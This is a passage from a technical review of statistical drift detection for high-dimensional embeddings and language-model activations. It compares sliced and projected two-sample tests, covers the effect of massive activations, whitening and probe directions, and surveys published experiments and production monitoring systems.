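Here n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes, and Σ̂ is the covariance matrix estimated from the data. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions with more variance. But Σ̂ has no inverse when there are more dimensions than vectors, and the test is weak even when there are only slightly fewer dimensions than vectors.

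Lopes and colleagues therefore draw one random k × d matrix, use it to project both samples to k dimensions, and apply Hotelling's test there. For Gaussian data with a common covariance matrix, the threshold is exact. The tendency of random projections to look Gaussian helps here because it should keep the threshold approximately right for other data too. A larger k preserves more of the shift but leaves less data for estimating each entry of the projected covariance matrix. When the noise is equal in all directions, the best k is half the total number of vectors.

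Lopes and colleagues prove that, for a shift in a random direction, this beats a direct comparison of means if the total sample size is a large enough multiple of the participation ratio. The required multiple is greater than 4 and increases as k approaches d. Their proof also needs conditions that prevent any direction from having too little variance.

Suppose 16 directions have variance 255 and the other 4,080 have variance 1. Each group then has half the total variance, and the participation ratio is 64. For a shift of length 1 in a random direction, with z = 3, a direct comparison of means needs about 8,700 vectors in each sample. The projected Hotelling test needs only about 1,350, according to Lopes and colleagues' power formula, because the shift lies mostly in the low-variance directions and the test gives less weight to the 16 high-variance ones. With equal variance in all directions,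 the projected test still needs about 1,340 vectors, while the direct comparison needs only 540. An operator should therefore estimate the participation ratio before choosing between them.

### Why SIGReg can accept collapsed embeddings

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) directly tests how well slices detect a loss of dimensions, using SIGReg, the sliced Epps–Pulley penalty that Balestriero and LeCun use in training. Das and Chaudhari created batches of 256 embeddings in 64 dimensions, confined each batch to a random lower-dimensional subspace, and used gradient descent to move the points within it to minimize SIGReg. They then compared the resulting SIGReg values with those of 64-dimensional Gaussian batches. A test at the 5 percent level accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90 percent of those confined to 32.

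Their explanation begins with ordinary Gaussian batches that have equal variance in r of d directions and none in the rest, scaled so that the total variance is d. On a random slice, the projected variance averages 1, just as it does for the target Gaussian. The only sign of the missing dimensions is that this variance differs from slice to slice. Das and Chaudhari prove that the variance of these differences is

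2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)).

In a batch of m embeddings, sampling noise alone causes the variance measured on a slice to fluctuate, with a variance of about 2/m. For d = 64, r = 48 and m = 256, sampling noise contributes 0.008 and missing dimensions contribute 0.010, so the two are hard to tell apart on any one slice.

A larger batch makes the difference clearer because SIGReg multiplies the squared gap between characteristic functions by the batch size, m. The part due to missing dimensions grows in proportion to m, while the part due to sampling noise stays level. Averaging over more slices makes the result steadier but leaves the expected gap unchanged, because each slice has the same expected value. In the experiment with 48 dimensions, SIGReg rejected the optimized batches once they contained 1,024 embeddings, and more slices did not help.

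For a fixed fraction r/d, the formula's value falls roughly as 1/d. At d = 4,096 with half the dimensions missing, the batch must have about 4,100 vectors for the slice-to-slice differences to match the sampling noise.

These results are too pessimistic for an operator's situation because gradient descent optimized the batches to pass. For an ordinary Gaussian batch confined to 32 of 64 dimensions, the formula gives 0.030, nearly four times the sampling noise. Optimization can offset that excess by removing random irregularities that a genuine Gaussian sample would have. The optimized 48-dimensional batches had lower SIGReg values than any of the genuine ones. For ordinary windows, extra slices still reduce the random spread of the statistic, and Yan and Zhang's results suggest that covariance changes of this size start to become detectable once the sample size exceeds √d, well before it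 reaches d.

SIGReg's target is also a fixed Gaussian, whereas a monitor's reference sample adds its own noise but doesn't have to be Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari show that, when the total variance is fixed, the expected SIGReg value depends on the covariance matrix only through its participation ratio, to a good approximation. Moving variance from one set of directions to another while keeping that ratio the same would therefore leave the expected value nearly the same. A two-sample statistic could still detect the change.

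Measuring the participation ratio accurately takes many vectors. Das and Chaudhari note that 256 samples from a 64-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances give a ratio of about 51 instead of 64. By the same calculation, 1,000 samples from such a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions would give a ratio of only about 800. They avoided most of this error by using 10,000 validation images for an encoder trained with SIGReg, which encourages equal variance in every direction. The encoder's 64-dimensional embeddings had a participation ratio of 23 at epoch 40 and 40 at epoch 200, so their variance was still uneven.

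Angles between embeddings reveal missing dimensions much more clearly than slices do. If we scale every embedding to length 1, the squared dot product of two embeddings averages 1/d, or 0.0156, in a genuine 64-dimensional Gaussian batch. Das and Chaudhari prove that for 256 embeddings confined to 32 dimensions, the average is at least 0.027, however gradient descent arranges the points. Across genuine batches, this average has a standard deviation of only about 0.0001. Their angle-based penalty rejected every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted.

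## Can better-chosen directions recover the lost power?

For a shift of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, a test along the known direction of the shift needs 18 vectors in each sample, while one that averages over all slices needs 540. The max-sliced distance is meant to close this gap by searching the data for the slice where the two samples differ most. An operator can also choose slices before seeing the window, using the reference sample or knowledge of what certain directions mean.

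### The price of searching

When there are more dimensions than vectors, a search for a direction that separates the reference vectors from the window always finds one, even if nothing has changed. Suppose 100 reference vectors and a window of 100 vectors all come from the same standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions. There is a direction on which every reference vector projects to about 4.4 and every window vector to about −4.4. New vectors from the same Gaussian would project to values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, whichever sample they joined.

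Means behave the same way. The largest difference between the two projected means over all slices is the length of X̄ − Ȳ. In this example, chance alone makes that length about 9.05, and a real shift of length 1 would raise it only to about 9.10.

One remedy, which Nguyen describes for the max-sliced distance, is to split both the reference sample and the window into two parts. The operator finds the slice with the largest distance on the first parts, measures the distance along that slice on the second parts, and shuffles labels only among the second parts. Chance patterns in the first parts don't recur in the second, so the false alarm rate is correct. But if the operator uses half the data to estimate the direction of the shift in means, the estimate is mostly noise, and the whole test needs about 790 vectors in each sample, more than the 540 it was meant to reduce.

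The other remedy is to use all the data and repeat the search after every shuffle. Maillard and Saumard (2026), in *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference*, prove that the shuffled maximum stays close to its own average for statistics that take the largest difference in averages over a family of bounded functions. The bound on its fluctuations depends on the most variable single function, not on the number of functions, so searching infinitely many slices does not by itself make the threshold too noisy to use. In the Gaussian example, the maximum of 9.05 varies by only about 0.1 from sample to sample, but that is still twice the increase caused by the shift.

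For a difference in means, repeating the search gains no power. The maximum over slices is ‖X̄ − Ȳ‖, and the average squared difference over slices is ‖X̄ − Ȳ‖²/d. Both increase with ‖X̄ − Ȳ‖, so permutation tests based on them raise alarms on the same data, and both need 540 vectors. To gain power, the operator has to search fewer directions.

### Searching a few coordinates at a time

The simplest restricted search checks only the coordinate axes. *Distribution and correlation free two-sample test of high-dimensional means* (2019) develops a test of this kind, which takes the largest difference in means on any single coordinate and sets the threshold with a bootstrap. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, such a test needs about 64 vectors to detect a shift of length 1 that falls entirely on one coordinate, and about 10,000 if the shift is spread evenly over all 4,096. These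 figures are for 90 percent detection at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Comparing whole mean vectors requires 540 in either case.

The max-sliced test that Hu and Lin published in 2025 falls between these extremes. As Nguyen describes it, the test searches only directions with at most *s* nonzero coordinates and computes the order-1 Wasserstein distance along each one. To set the threshold, it repeats this search in every bootstrap round. An exact search is hard because in 4,096 dimensions there are already 11 billion ways to choose three coordinates.

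*Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (Hu and Lin, 2026) criticizes the earlier test for its computing time and for relying on a single projection, which can give it low power. The paper's new test splits the data in half. On the first half, it looks for a projection to *k* dimensions that makes the samples as different as possible, with a penalty that favours projections using few coordinates. It then trains a small neural network to give each projected vector a score that is high for one sample and low for the other. On the second half, it compares the two samples' average scores.

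Since nobody knows the right *k* or the right penalty in advance, the test tries three values of each, removes the correlations between the nine results, and keeps the largest. The threshold comes from the distribution of the largest of nine independent Gaussian values, so no shuffling is needed. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold is about 2.77 standard deviations, modestly higher than the 1.96 for a single candidate.

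Hu and Lin tested samples of 250 vectors each, repeating every experiment 500 times. The table gives the power in percent, first in 60 dimensions and then in 500.

| Change | Neural Wasserstein | Energy distance | Projected Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means, mostly of the first coordinate | 91, 68 | 91, 35 | 69, 14 |
| Variances, mostly of the first coordinate | 100, 100 | 51, 6 | 100, 50 |
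| Five coordinates, with the same means and variances | 100, 100 | 36, 7 | 100, 12 |
| Correlations among 60 coordinates | 100, 100 | 33, 5 | 100, 14 |

The energy distance averages over all slices, so its column shows how uniform slices perform when their number is unlimited. In 500 dimensions, they detect almost nothing except the mean shift. Zhu and Shao explain the last row in *Interpoint distance based two sample tests in high dimension*. They prove that in high dimensions, with small or medium samples, tests based on the energy distance or MMD are inconsistent when each coordinate keeps its own distribution and only the relations between coordinates change.

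The last column shows results for the test from *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance* (2020), which also learns a projection, but always projects to three dimensions and doesn't favour sparse projections. In 60 dimensions it detected three of the four changes every time, but in 500 dimensions it detected none of them more than about half the time.

The 500-dimensional experiments suit a sparse search because every change is concentrated in a minority of the coordinates. In the mean shift, for example, the first coordinate moves by 0.64 and the second by only 0.08. The experiments don't include a change spread evenly over all 500 coordinates, where sparse searches should do worst. The threshold is also only approximate. A variant that directly limits the number of nonzero entries detected a change in 7 percent of unchanged non-Gaussian pairs, against a target of 5 percent.

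In the same paper, the smallest distance at which the power theorem guarantees detection grows at least in proportion to *d* when the search covers all projections. For sparse projections with a fixed number of nonzero entries, this distance grows only with powers of log *d*.

The result also depends on how the data are split. Hu and Lin recommend repeating the test on 5 to 10 random splits and combining the results, which improves both power and stability. Each split requires training nine projections and nine networks again, so the test is suited to daily runs on selected layers, or to use after a monitor that needs less compute has raised an alarm.

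A learned projection can also be nonlinear. Xie and co-authors (2024) prove finite-sample guarantees for the kernel max-sliced distance, which is computed by searching for the best nonlinear function that maps each vector to one number. This search is wider than one over linear projections, so splitting or recalibration is even more important.

### The argument for keeping uniform slices

*Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices* argues that searching for good slices is often unnecessary. It assumes that all the data, before and after the change, lie in a *k*-dimensional subspace of the full *d*-dimensional space. Only the part of a random slice θ inside the subspace affects the projections, so projecting onto θ is the same as projecting onto a random slice within the subspace and multiplying by the length of that part. On average over slices,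 this makes the sliced distance smaller by a constant factor than it would be if every slice lay within the subspace. For order 2 the factor is √(k/d), or one eighth for a 64-dimensional subspace of 4,096 dimensions.

Multiplying the final distance by a single number therefore corrects for the uninformative part of every slice. When a network is trained to reduce the distance, this amounts to changing the learning rate. In the paper's experiments, on tasks such as colour transfer and image generation, ordinary slices with a well-chosen learning rate often matched more complicated methods.

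The constant makes no difference in a test, because it multiplies both the statistic and its threshold. The argument is still useful for monitoring because it means that empty dimensions don't make a shift harder to detect, which is why a shift among 64 equally variable directions took 68 vectors to detect instead of 540. But by this argument, a slice is informative if it lines up with the data, and a monitor needs slices that line up with the change, which may not be the same ones. In language models, the directions with the most variance are often the least interesting.

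### A few coordinates can dominate every slice

Some language model activations contain a few extremely large values, known as massive activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through 27 open models. In Gemma 3 27B, the largest value was 696,320, in a token whose median value was 31 (ignoring signs). In Qwen3.5 27B, which is the same size, they were 167 and 0.2. The largest values can also grow during training. In the Ling-mini series, the maximum rose from 7,648 at the earliest checkpoint to 10,240 at the latest, so operators should measure it again after each model update.

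These values carry little information about the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the weights of one early layer and finds that the tokens carrying them have highly consistent properties across inputs. Yet they can account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, held 70 to 99.9 percent of the total in the middle layers of ten models.

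A random slice will partly overlap any such direction. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1, but the first token of each 500-token prompt also has a value of 10,000 in one coordinate. On a typical slice in 4,096 dimensions, that coordinate adds about 156 to the first token's projection, while the other tokens' projections have a standard deviation of 1. One token in 500 then produces about 98 percent of the variance in the projections. Detecting a shift of length 1 in the other coordinates takes about 1.7 million vectors by the formula for unequal variances, even with unlimited slices.

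The monitor would also raise alarms for irrelevant changes, such as a change in prompt length when the operator is looking for a change in subject matter. If the average prompt shortens from 500 tokens to 400, first tokens make up a larger share of all tokens, and the mean activation moves by a distance of 5.

The simplest repair is to leave out the first token, but this doesn't work for every model. Delisle and Tan found that leaving it out cut the first component's share of variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Differences in how researchers treat the first token may explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of only 30 to 40 for the closely related Llama 3 8B, but about 8,000 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. In that study, models with large values in their middle layers needed one or two components to reach 50 to 90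 percent of the variance there, while the others needed hundreds.

Another repair is to discard tokens whose activation vectors are unusually long. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on a Qwen model, and each removed about 0.8 percent of the tokens at the early and middle layers they tested. A third repair is to subtract the first principal component from every activation, which takes about 8,000 multiplications per vector in 4,096 dimensions. The operator can monitor the subtracted part separately, as a single number, in case a fault affects the massive activations.

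### Principal components and whitening

Principal components can also serve as slices. The operator computes the covariance matrix once and projects every activation onto the few dozen directions of greatest variance. This works well if changes tend to happen where the activations already vary most. But in a model with massive activations, the first component mostly reflects which tokens carry them. And in any model, a change confined to low-variance directions doesn't show up in any of the components the operator keeps.

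Whitening instead gives every direction equal variance. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which subtracts the mean, rotates the vectors onto the principal components, and divides each component by its standard deviation. This made the variances of held-out activations much more even in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which used small models with one, two or four layers. Random slices of whitened activations then weight all directions equally.

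Neither method requires splitting the sample if the operator computes the directions from an earlier reference batch, or from the pooled vectors without using their labels. Shuffling the labels does not change these directions, so the permutation test stays exact.

Whitening can greatly reduce or increase the number of vectors needed to detect a shift, depending on the shift's direction. In the earlier example, 16 directions had variance 255 and the other 4,080 had variance 1. A direct comparison of means needed 8,700 vectors to detect a shift of length 1 in a random direction. Perfect whitening would reduce this to about 540, since nearly all of the shift lies in the low-variance directions. But if the shift lies entirely within the 16 high-variance directions, whitening shrinks it by a factor of 16, and the number needed rises to about 140,000.

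In practice, the operator has to estimate the variances, and the estimates are least reliable in the weakest directions. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) whitens with a covariance matrix computed from 600 activations at each layer, and adds 0.001 to every variance so that the matrix has an inverse. The study uses whitening to compare two directions, but the same method would be risky in a monitor. In 4,096 dimensions, 600 vectors leave at least 3,497 directions with an estimated variance of exactly zero. Whitening would multiply the true variance in each of these by 1,000, and their noise would swamp the other directions.

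A safer version of whitening keeps only the components with the most variance. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) whitens the top 256 of 768 components, which hold 99.7 percent of the variance. A monitor built this way would miss any change confined to the other 512.

Removing only the first component may bring most of the benefit of whitening at much lower risk. Delisle and Tan compared the two approaches in training sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions. On Qwen2.5 7B, whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39.4 percent, and removing that component reduced it by 37.6 percent. Whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value, while removal lowered it. The study measured reconstruction error, not power, but the results suggest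 trying removal first.

### Probes and sparse features as slices

An operator who knows what kind of change would matter can use a direction that already has a meaning. Dividing the weight vector of a linear activation probe by its length gives one such slice. For example, a probe trained to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks gives each conversation a score, and a two-sample test on these scores can detect a rise in such requests. The features of a sparse autoencoder provide thousands more slices without labelled examples.

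Testing a fixed list of directions takes little extra data. With independent coordinates of variance 1, a Bonferroni correction and 90 percent power, ten probes need about 33 vectors in each sample to detect a shift of length 1, if one of them points exactly along it. A dictionary of 16,384 features needs about 71. The required sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the list's length, so even a long list needs far fewer than 540 vectors, provided it contains a good match. If the closest feature has a cosine of 0.7 with the shift, the dictionary needs about 145 vectors, twice as many. A direction unrelated to the shift typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with it, no better than a random direction.

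Sparse features also depend partly on the random seed used in training. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders several times on the same activations, changing only the seed. They ranked the features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart (a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7) in another run, compared with only about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The cause was again the first principal component, which each autoencoder rebuilt from a different set of features.

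A monitor that used the 50 most important features would therefore mostly track an arbitrary breakdown of the massive activations. In the affected models, Delisle and Tan found that between 4 and 39.5 percent of the top features recurred. Removing the first component before training raised this to between 73 and 99.5 percent. With an existing autoencoder, the operator can instead leave out every feature whose squared cosine with the first component is 0.01 or more. This excluded less than 4 percent of the features, and between 77.5 and 96 percent of the new top 50 recurred. However, the autoencoders left 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained, and a change in that unexplained part might not appear in any feature.

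### A mixed design

Uniform slices require no guess about the change, and the sliced permutation test has a guarantee that covers every pair of bounded distributions far enough apart in sliced distance. Chosen directions can need less than a tenth as much data when the guess is right, but a monitor that used only chosen directions could miss a large change entirely. Combining the two takes little extra data.

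The operator first removes the dominant component and monitors it separately. The remaining activations go through two tests, one on uniform slices and one on a list of, say, ten probes. Each test has a false alarm rate of 2.5 percent instead of 5, so by the Bonferroni argument their combined rate is still at most 5 percent. With unlimited slices, the stricter threshold raises the number of vectors needed to detect a shift of length 1 from 540 to about 600. For a shift along one of the probes, the number rises from 33 to about 37.

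A continuous monitor can add a learned direction without giving up half of each window to learn it. It learns the direction from yesterday's window and tests it on today's. The betting test for means also splits its data by time. This part of the monitor would miss a change that lasts only a day, but a change that persists gives it more data to learn from every day.

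## How well do these statistics detect drifting inputs in tests and in production?

Few studies have directly tested random projections as drift detectors. The broadest test used small images, and the teams that have described large production monitoring systems chose other methods.

### Random projections of pixels

Rabanser and colleagues altered the test images from two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). They added noise, rotated and zoomed the images, perturbed them to fool a classifier, or removed some of the images of one class. They applied most alterations at several strengths and to 10, 50 or 100 percent of the images. Each detector compared 10 to 10,000 images from the altered set with unaltered ones, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent.

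Most of the detectors first reduced each image to a few numbers. One used 32 sparse random projections, whose weights are mostly zero. Others used 32 principal components, the 32-number code of an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it), or the ten class probabilities (softmax outputs) of a trained classifier. These detectors then ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each number separately, with a Bonferroni correction. The KS test measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves F and G. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected.

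| Numbers tested | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Principal components | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Random projections | 27 | 55 | 68 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Trained autoencoder | 38 | 55 | 69 |
| Classifier's softmax outputs | 47 | 70 | 79 |

Random projections came last at 100 images, but with 1,000 they matched everything except the softmax outputs.

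The softmax outputs probably performed best because training makes them respond to what distinguishes the classes and largely ignore the rest. Most of the simulated shifts either changed the mix of classes or made images harder to recognize, and both affect class probabilities. A random mixture of pixels also varies with brightness, stroke width and position, which makes shifts harder to detect. The Bonferroni correction is also less strict for ten softmax outputs than for 32 projections. But the softmax detector would miss a shift that doesn't change the class probabilities. It detected the weakest noise shift only 10 percent of the time, even with 10,000 images.

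These were projections of pixels, so the experiment doesn't show how well random slices work on a trained network's activations. The untrained autoencoder is also a kind of random projection, since its weights are random, but its filters use the layout of an image. When a single MMD test compared all 32 numbers jointly, the untrained autoencoder was the best reduction, detecting 61 percent of shifts at 1,000 images, compared with 54 percent for sparse projections. A random projection may therefore work better when it starts from a representation that suits the data.

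### Later tests on images and language

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet photographs, using three pretrained networks and a reference sample of 49,000 images. They measured the probability that a detector gives a shifted window a higher score than an unshifted one, where 50 percent is chance. With KS tests on the softmax outputs of ResNet50, this probability was 61 percent for windows of 10 images, 87 percent for 50 and 100 percent for 1,000. With the same tests on the network's embeddings, which are activations from near its output, it was 72, 81 and 86 percent. The embeddings therefore worked better than the softmax outputs only for windows of 10 images. Each test used one coordinate at a time, and none used random slices.

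Their own detector reduces each image to one number, the network's confidence. It stores ten confidence thresholds, each with a lower bound on the share of ordinary images that should exceed it, and raises an alarm if too few images in the window do. It scored 78 percent with 10 images and 95 percent with 50. In a simulation with a million reference images, it took about 0.0005 seconds per window, while the KS test on softmax outputs took 95 seconds. Sorting the reference values once and storing them could remove much of that difference. The detector is one-sided, so it would not flag a window of unusually easy images.

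*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a nearest-neighbour test for language. The test pools the reference sample with the window being checked and counts the reference vectors whose nearest neighbour is also a reference vector. With 250 vectors in each sample, the expected count is about 125 if both samples have the same distribution. On Gaussian data in up to 2,500 dimensions, MMD and Hotelling's test detected mean shifts better than ASK-NN, but ASK-NN performed best when the window had a larger variance than the reference sample.

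High-dimensional geometry explains this result. If the window is more spread out than the reference sample, almost every vector in either sample has its nearest neighbour in the reference sample, so the count rises well above 125. The count falls when the window is less spread out, because most nearest neighbours are then in the window. ASK-NN raises an alarm only when the count is high, so it could miss a window in which users had narrowed to a few subjects. The Gaussian experiments included only increases in variance, so they did not test this case.

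Zakharov and colleagues also used text embeddings to compare human-written abstracts with ones by GPT-4. Most of the tests distinguished the two at moderate sample sizes. ASK-NN's false alarm rate differed from the intended 5 percent when its threshold came from a formula for large samples, but setting the threshold by shuffling labels corrected this.

Another experiment used language model activations to detect hallucinations, statements that the supplied context doesn't support. For each exchange, the test compared the activations of the prompt tokens with those of the response tokens and used the result as a hallucination score. The table shows the percentage of the time a hallucinated response would score higher than a sound one, for two models on three sets of questions or summaries.

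| Method | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ASK-NN | 72, 62, 69 | 66, 54, 78 |
| MMD | 69, 60, 73 | 64, 53, 68 |
| Approximate Wasserstein distance in full space | 58, 49, 62 | 51, 47, 75 |

These scores are modest, and several are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The experiment also evaluates one response at a time, so it is only indirect evidence about drift. But it shows that the choice of two-sample statistic matters on real activations, and that a Wasserstein distance is not always a good choice.

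### Direct tests of sliced distances

There are few published tests of sliced Wasserstein distances on embeddings or hidden states (another name for activations), and fewer still on a live stream. The closest is Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, who use slices to compare generated text with real text. Their method has four steps:

1. Run each text through a fixed transformer and keep the activations of all its tokens.
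2. Project those activations onto a random slice and sort the values, which gives the text's quantile function.
3. Multiply the quantile function by a second random function and integrate, which gives one number for the whole text.
4. Compare the two lists of numbers, one per text, using the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance.

The final distance averages the squared results over many pairs of random choices. SOL detected random tokens inserted near the beginning of a text, which MAUVE, an established measure, missed when it used only the last token's activation. SOL also detected generators that repeat themselves, whereas perplexity under a reference model, a common quality measure, improved when Kornhardt and colleagues replaced part of a sample with copies of one text.

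SOL would suit monitoring because it reduces each conversation to one number per pair of random choices without first averaging the tokens, which would lose their spread. An operator could set the threshold by shuffling whole conversations. But Kornhardt and colleagues evaluated text generators and did not measure false alarms or detection delay on live traffic.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested a sliced Wasserstein distance, though not on activations. They used a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They inserted four kinds of artificial drift and compared successive parts of the table with a fixed reference sample. When drift was strong, the sliced distance with 100 slices had a correlation of 0.82 with the amount of drift, compared with 0.94 for MMD with random Fourier features.

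The MMD test detected 80 percent of drifted sections with 3 percent false alarms, while the sliced distance had about 10 percent false alarms. These false alarm rates are not fairly comparable because Pullu and colleagues calibrated the MMD threshold on unchanged data but used a fixed threshold for the sliced distance. The correlations are better evidence that MMD tracked this drift more closely, since they don't depend on a threshold. Neither method worked reliably when the drift changed less than about 0.6 percent of the labels.

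The Trendyol experiment used only 11 numbers per row, so it hardly tests dilution. On a typical slice, a shift keeps about 30 percent of its length in 11 dimensions but only 1.6 percent in 4,096. Separate KS tests on each column raised an alarm on every section, drifted or not, and this failure may be the experiment's most useful lesson for activations. Columns that behaved like identifiers had very different values in the reference sample and the later sections because of how the team sampled the data. A system prompt that includes today's date could cause a similar problem in a language model by shifting the activations every day.

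### Slow drift in a replayed stream

*Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025), a master's-level study at Delft University of Technology, compared two kinds of score for detecting slow drift. Vector scores measure how far new embeddings lie from a running average of old ones. Distribution scores compare the spread of values, for example with a Wasserstein distance on each coordinate. When Bruin shuffled a quarter of the words in each text, vector scores reached 72 percent of their full range and distribution scores reached 28 percent. With more shuffling, vector scores levelled off, while distribution scores kept rising.

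Bruin also replayed Amazon fashion reviews from 2015 to 2023 through a recommendation model trained on the early ones. Vector scores crossed a warning level of 0.25 on average 87 days before the model's performance began to fall, and distribution scores crossed it 34 days after. The reviews came from a public dataset, not from monitoring a live system, though the thesis calls them production data. The two kinds of score also have different scales, and vector scores gave more false alarms, so part of the 121-day difference may come from using the same warning level for both.

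Reducing embeddings to 50 principal components before computing vector scores cut the scores' response to the strongest shuffling to about a third. Bruin didn't test random slices, which might avoid this loss if the drift lay outside the main components.

### What deployed systems use instead

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) reports on 18 months of use at Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring software. The researchers divide the reference embeddings into about ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres. They then compare each cluster's share of the vectors with its share in a later window, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two histograms. They rejected a regular grid because it would have far too many cells, and decision trees because they split along coordinate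 axes, which the structure of embeddings rarely follows.

Random slices avoid both of those problems, but a cluster has the advantage that a person can read its texts. In one deployment, the system monitored search queries on an online design platform, with 500,000 reference queries and 1.3 million live ones over two and a half months. The drift score rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. Engineers found that a change to the data pipeline that week had affected those queries. Users of the system wanted this kind of explanation as well as an alarm, so the company added example texts, distinctive words and two-dimensional maps of the data.

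At about 17,000 queries a day, a cluster that normally holds 10 percent of queries varies by chance by only about 0.23 percentage points. Cluster shares are therefore very sensitive to changes in the mix of topics. They are less useful for detecting changes within a topic, because vectors can move without crossing into another cluster.

Gupta and colleagues also found some indirect support for random projections. They computed drift scores from randomly chosen coordinates of each embedding, and the scores improved little beyond about 256 coordinates, even for embeddings with 1,536. The experiment used ten clusters and tested changes in topic or time period, so subtler drift might need more coordinates.

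Microsoft could not use most of these methods because, for privacy reasons, its engineers could not inspect users' queries or take them out of the production environment. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system for an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. Inside the production environment, a language model labels each interaction by attributes such as intent, tone and subject. These labels and simple measurements such as word count make up 21 dimensions, and only the labels and measurements leave the environment. ProxyDrift then computes the drift score from daily totals.

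For each dimension, ProxyDrift computes an alignment score of 1 − d/d₀, with a minimum of zero. Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between production traffic and an evaluation set, and d₀ is the average distance after randomly reassigning the evaluation set's percentages to different categories. The score is 1 if the evaluation set matches production traffic and 0 if it is no closer to that traffic than the random arrangements are on average. The overall score gives less weight to dimensions that largely repeat others.

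An existing hand-made evaluation set for spreadsheet creation scored only 0.28, while a synthetic set built to match production scored 0.92. A language model rated the product's accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 5, at 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one, so the old set probably made the product look better than it was. This comparison shows a mismatch between testing and use, but the same scores can also track changes over time.

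Random projections could satisfy part of the privacy requirement, since a daily average of projected activations contains no text. But engineers could not use them to identify which kinds of query were missing from the evaluation set, or to write new queries. They can do both with ProxyDrift's labels, although the labels miss any change that the 21 dimensions don't describe.

Evidently AI, a company that maintains a monitoring library, also recommends a method other than random projections, namely training a classifier to distinguish reference embeddings from new ones. It compared methods by adding texts of one class to three datasets to simulate drift. The classifier gave consistent results with two embedding models, with and without principal components. A method that counts how many coordinates have moved failed to detect drift in food reviews. The company describes the work as a way to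 build intuition, not as academic research.

### When a detected change does no harm

Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift even between the original training and test images of MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. Many of the most unusual images were of the digit 6. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. A separate KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference was real, but their check found no harm from it.

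In another experiment, the reference sample showed objects from one side and the window showed them from the other. The detector easily detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, likewise notes that methods that compare distributions need no labels, but the shifts they detect may not affect performance.

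More data makes alarms about harmless changes more common, because a consistent test will detect any fixed difference, however small, given enough data. An operator with large windows should require a minimum size of change as well as statistical significance. Ordinary fluctuations are a useful baseline for setting that minimum. Seegmiller and Preum, for example, measured shift in 72 random samplings of prompts as well as in 192 pairings of training and test data.

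To check whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues train a classifier to recognize inputs from the new window, pick the inputs it most confidently assigns there, and have people label them. If the deployed model does badly on these inputs, the shift may be harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for only about one input in 100 to one in 1,000. Because the method selects extreme inputs, the model's accuracy on them can't be taken as its accuracy on the whole window.

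*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* estimates the overall error rate from many automatic judgements and a few human ones. Suppose an automatic judge finds errors in 8 percent of 10,000 answers. On 200 randomly chosen answers, it finds errors in 6 percent and people find them in 10 percent. Adding the 4-point difference to 8 percent gives a corrected estimate of 12 percent. One experiment used a general-purpose model as the automatic judge of a medical model. An alarm based on the corrected estimate responds when answers get worse, whether or not the inputs look different.

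User feedback can serve a similar purpose. Levit and colleagues linked ProxyDrift's labels to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on 5,293 interactions. Only seven of the 21 dimensions, including sentiment, intent and subject, had a stable relationship with satisfaction. Queries that expressed frustration received a thumbs-down 93 percent of the time, so a rise in such queries deserves attention sooner than, for example, a change in the requested file format.

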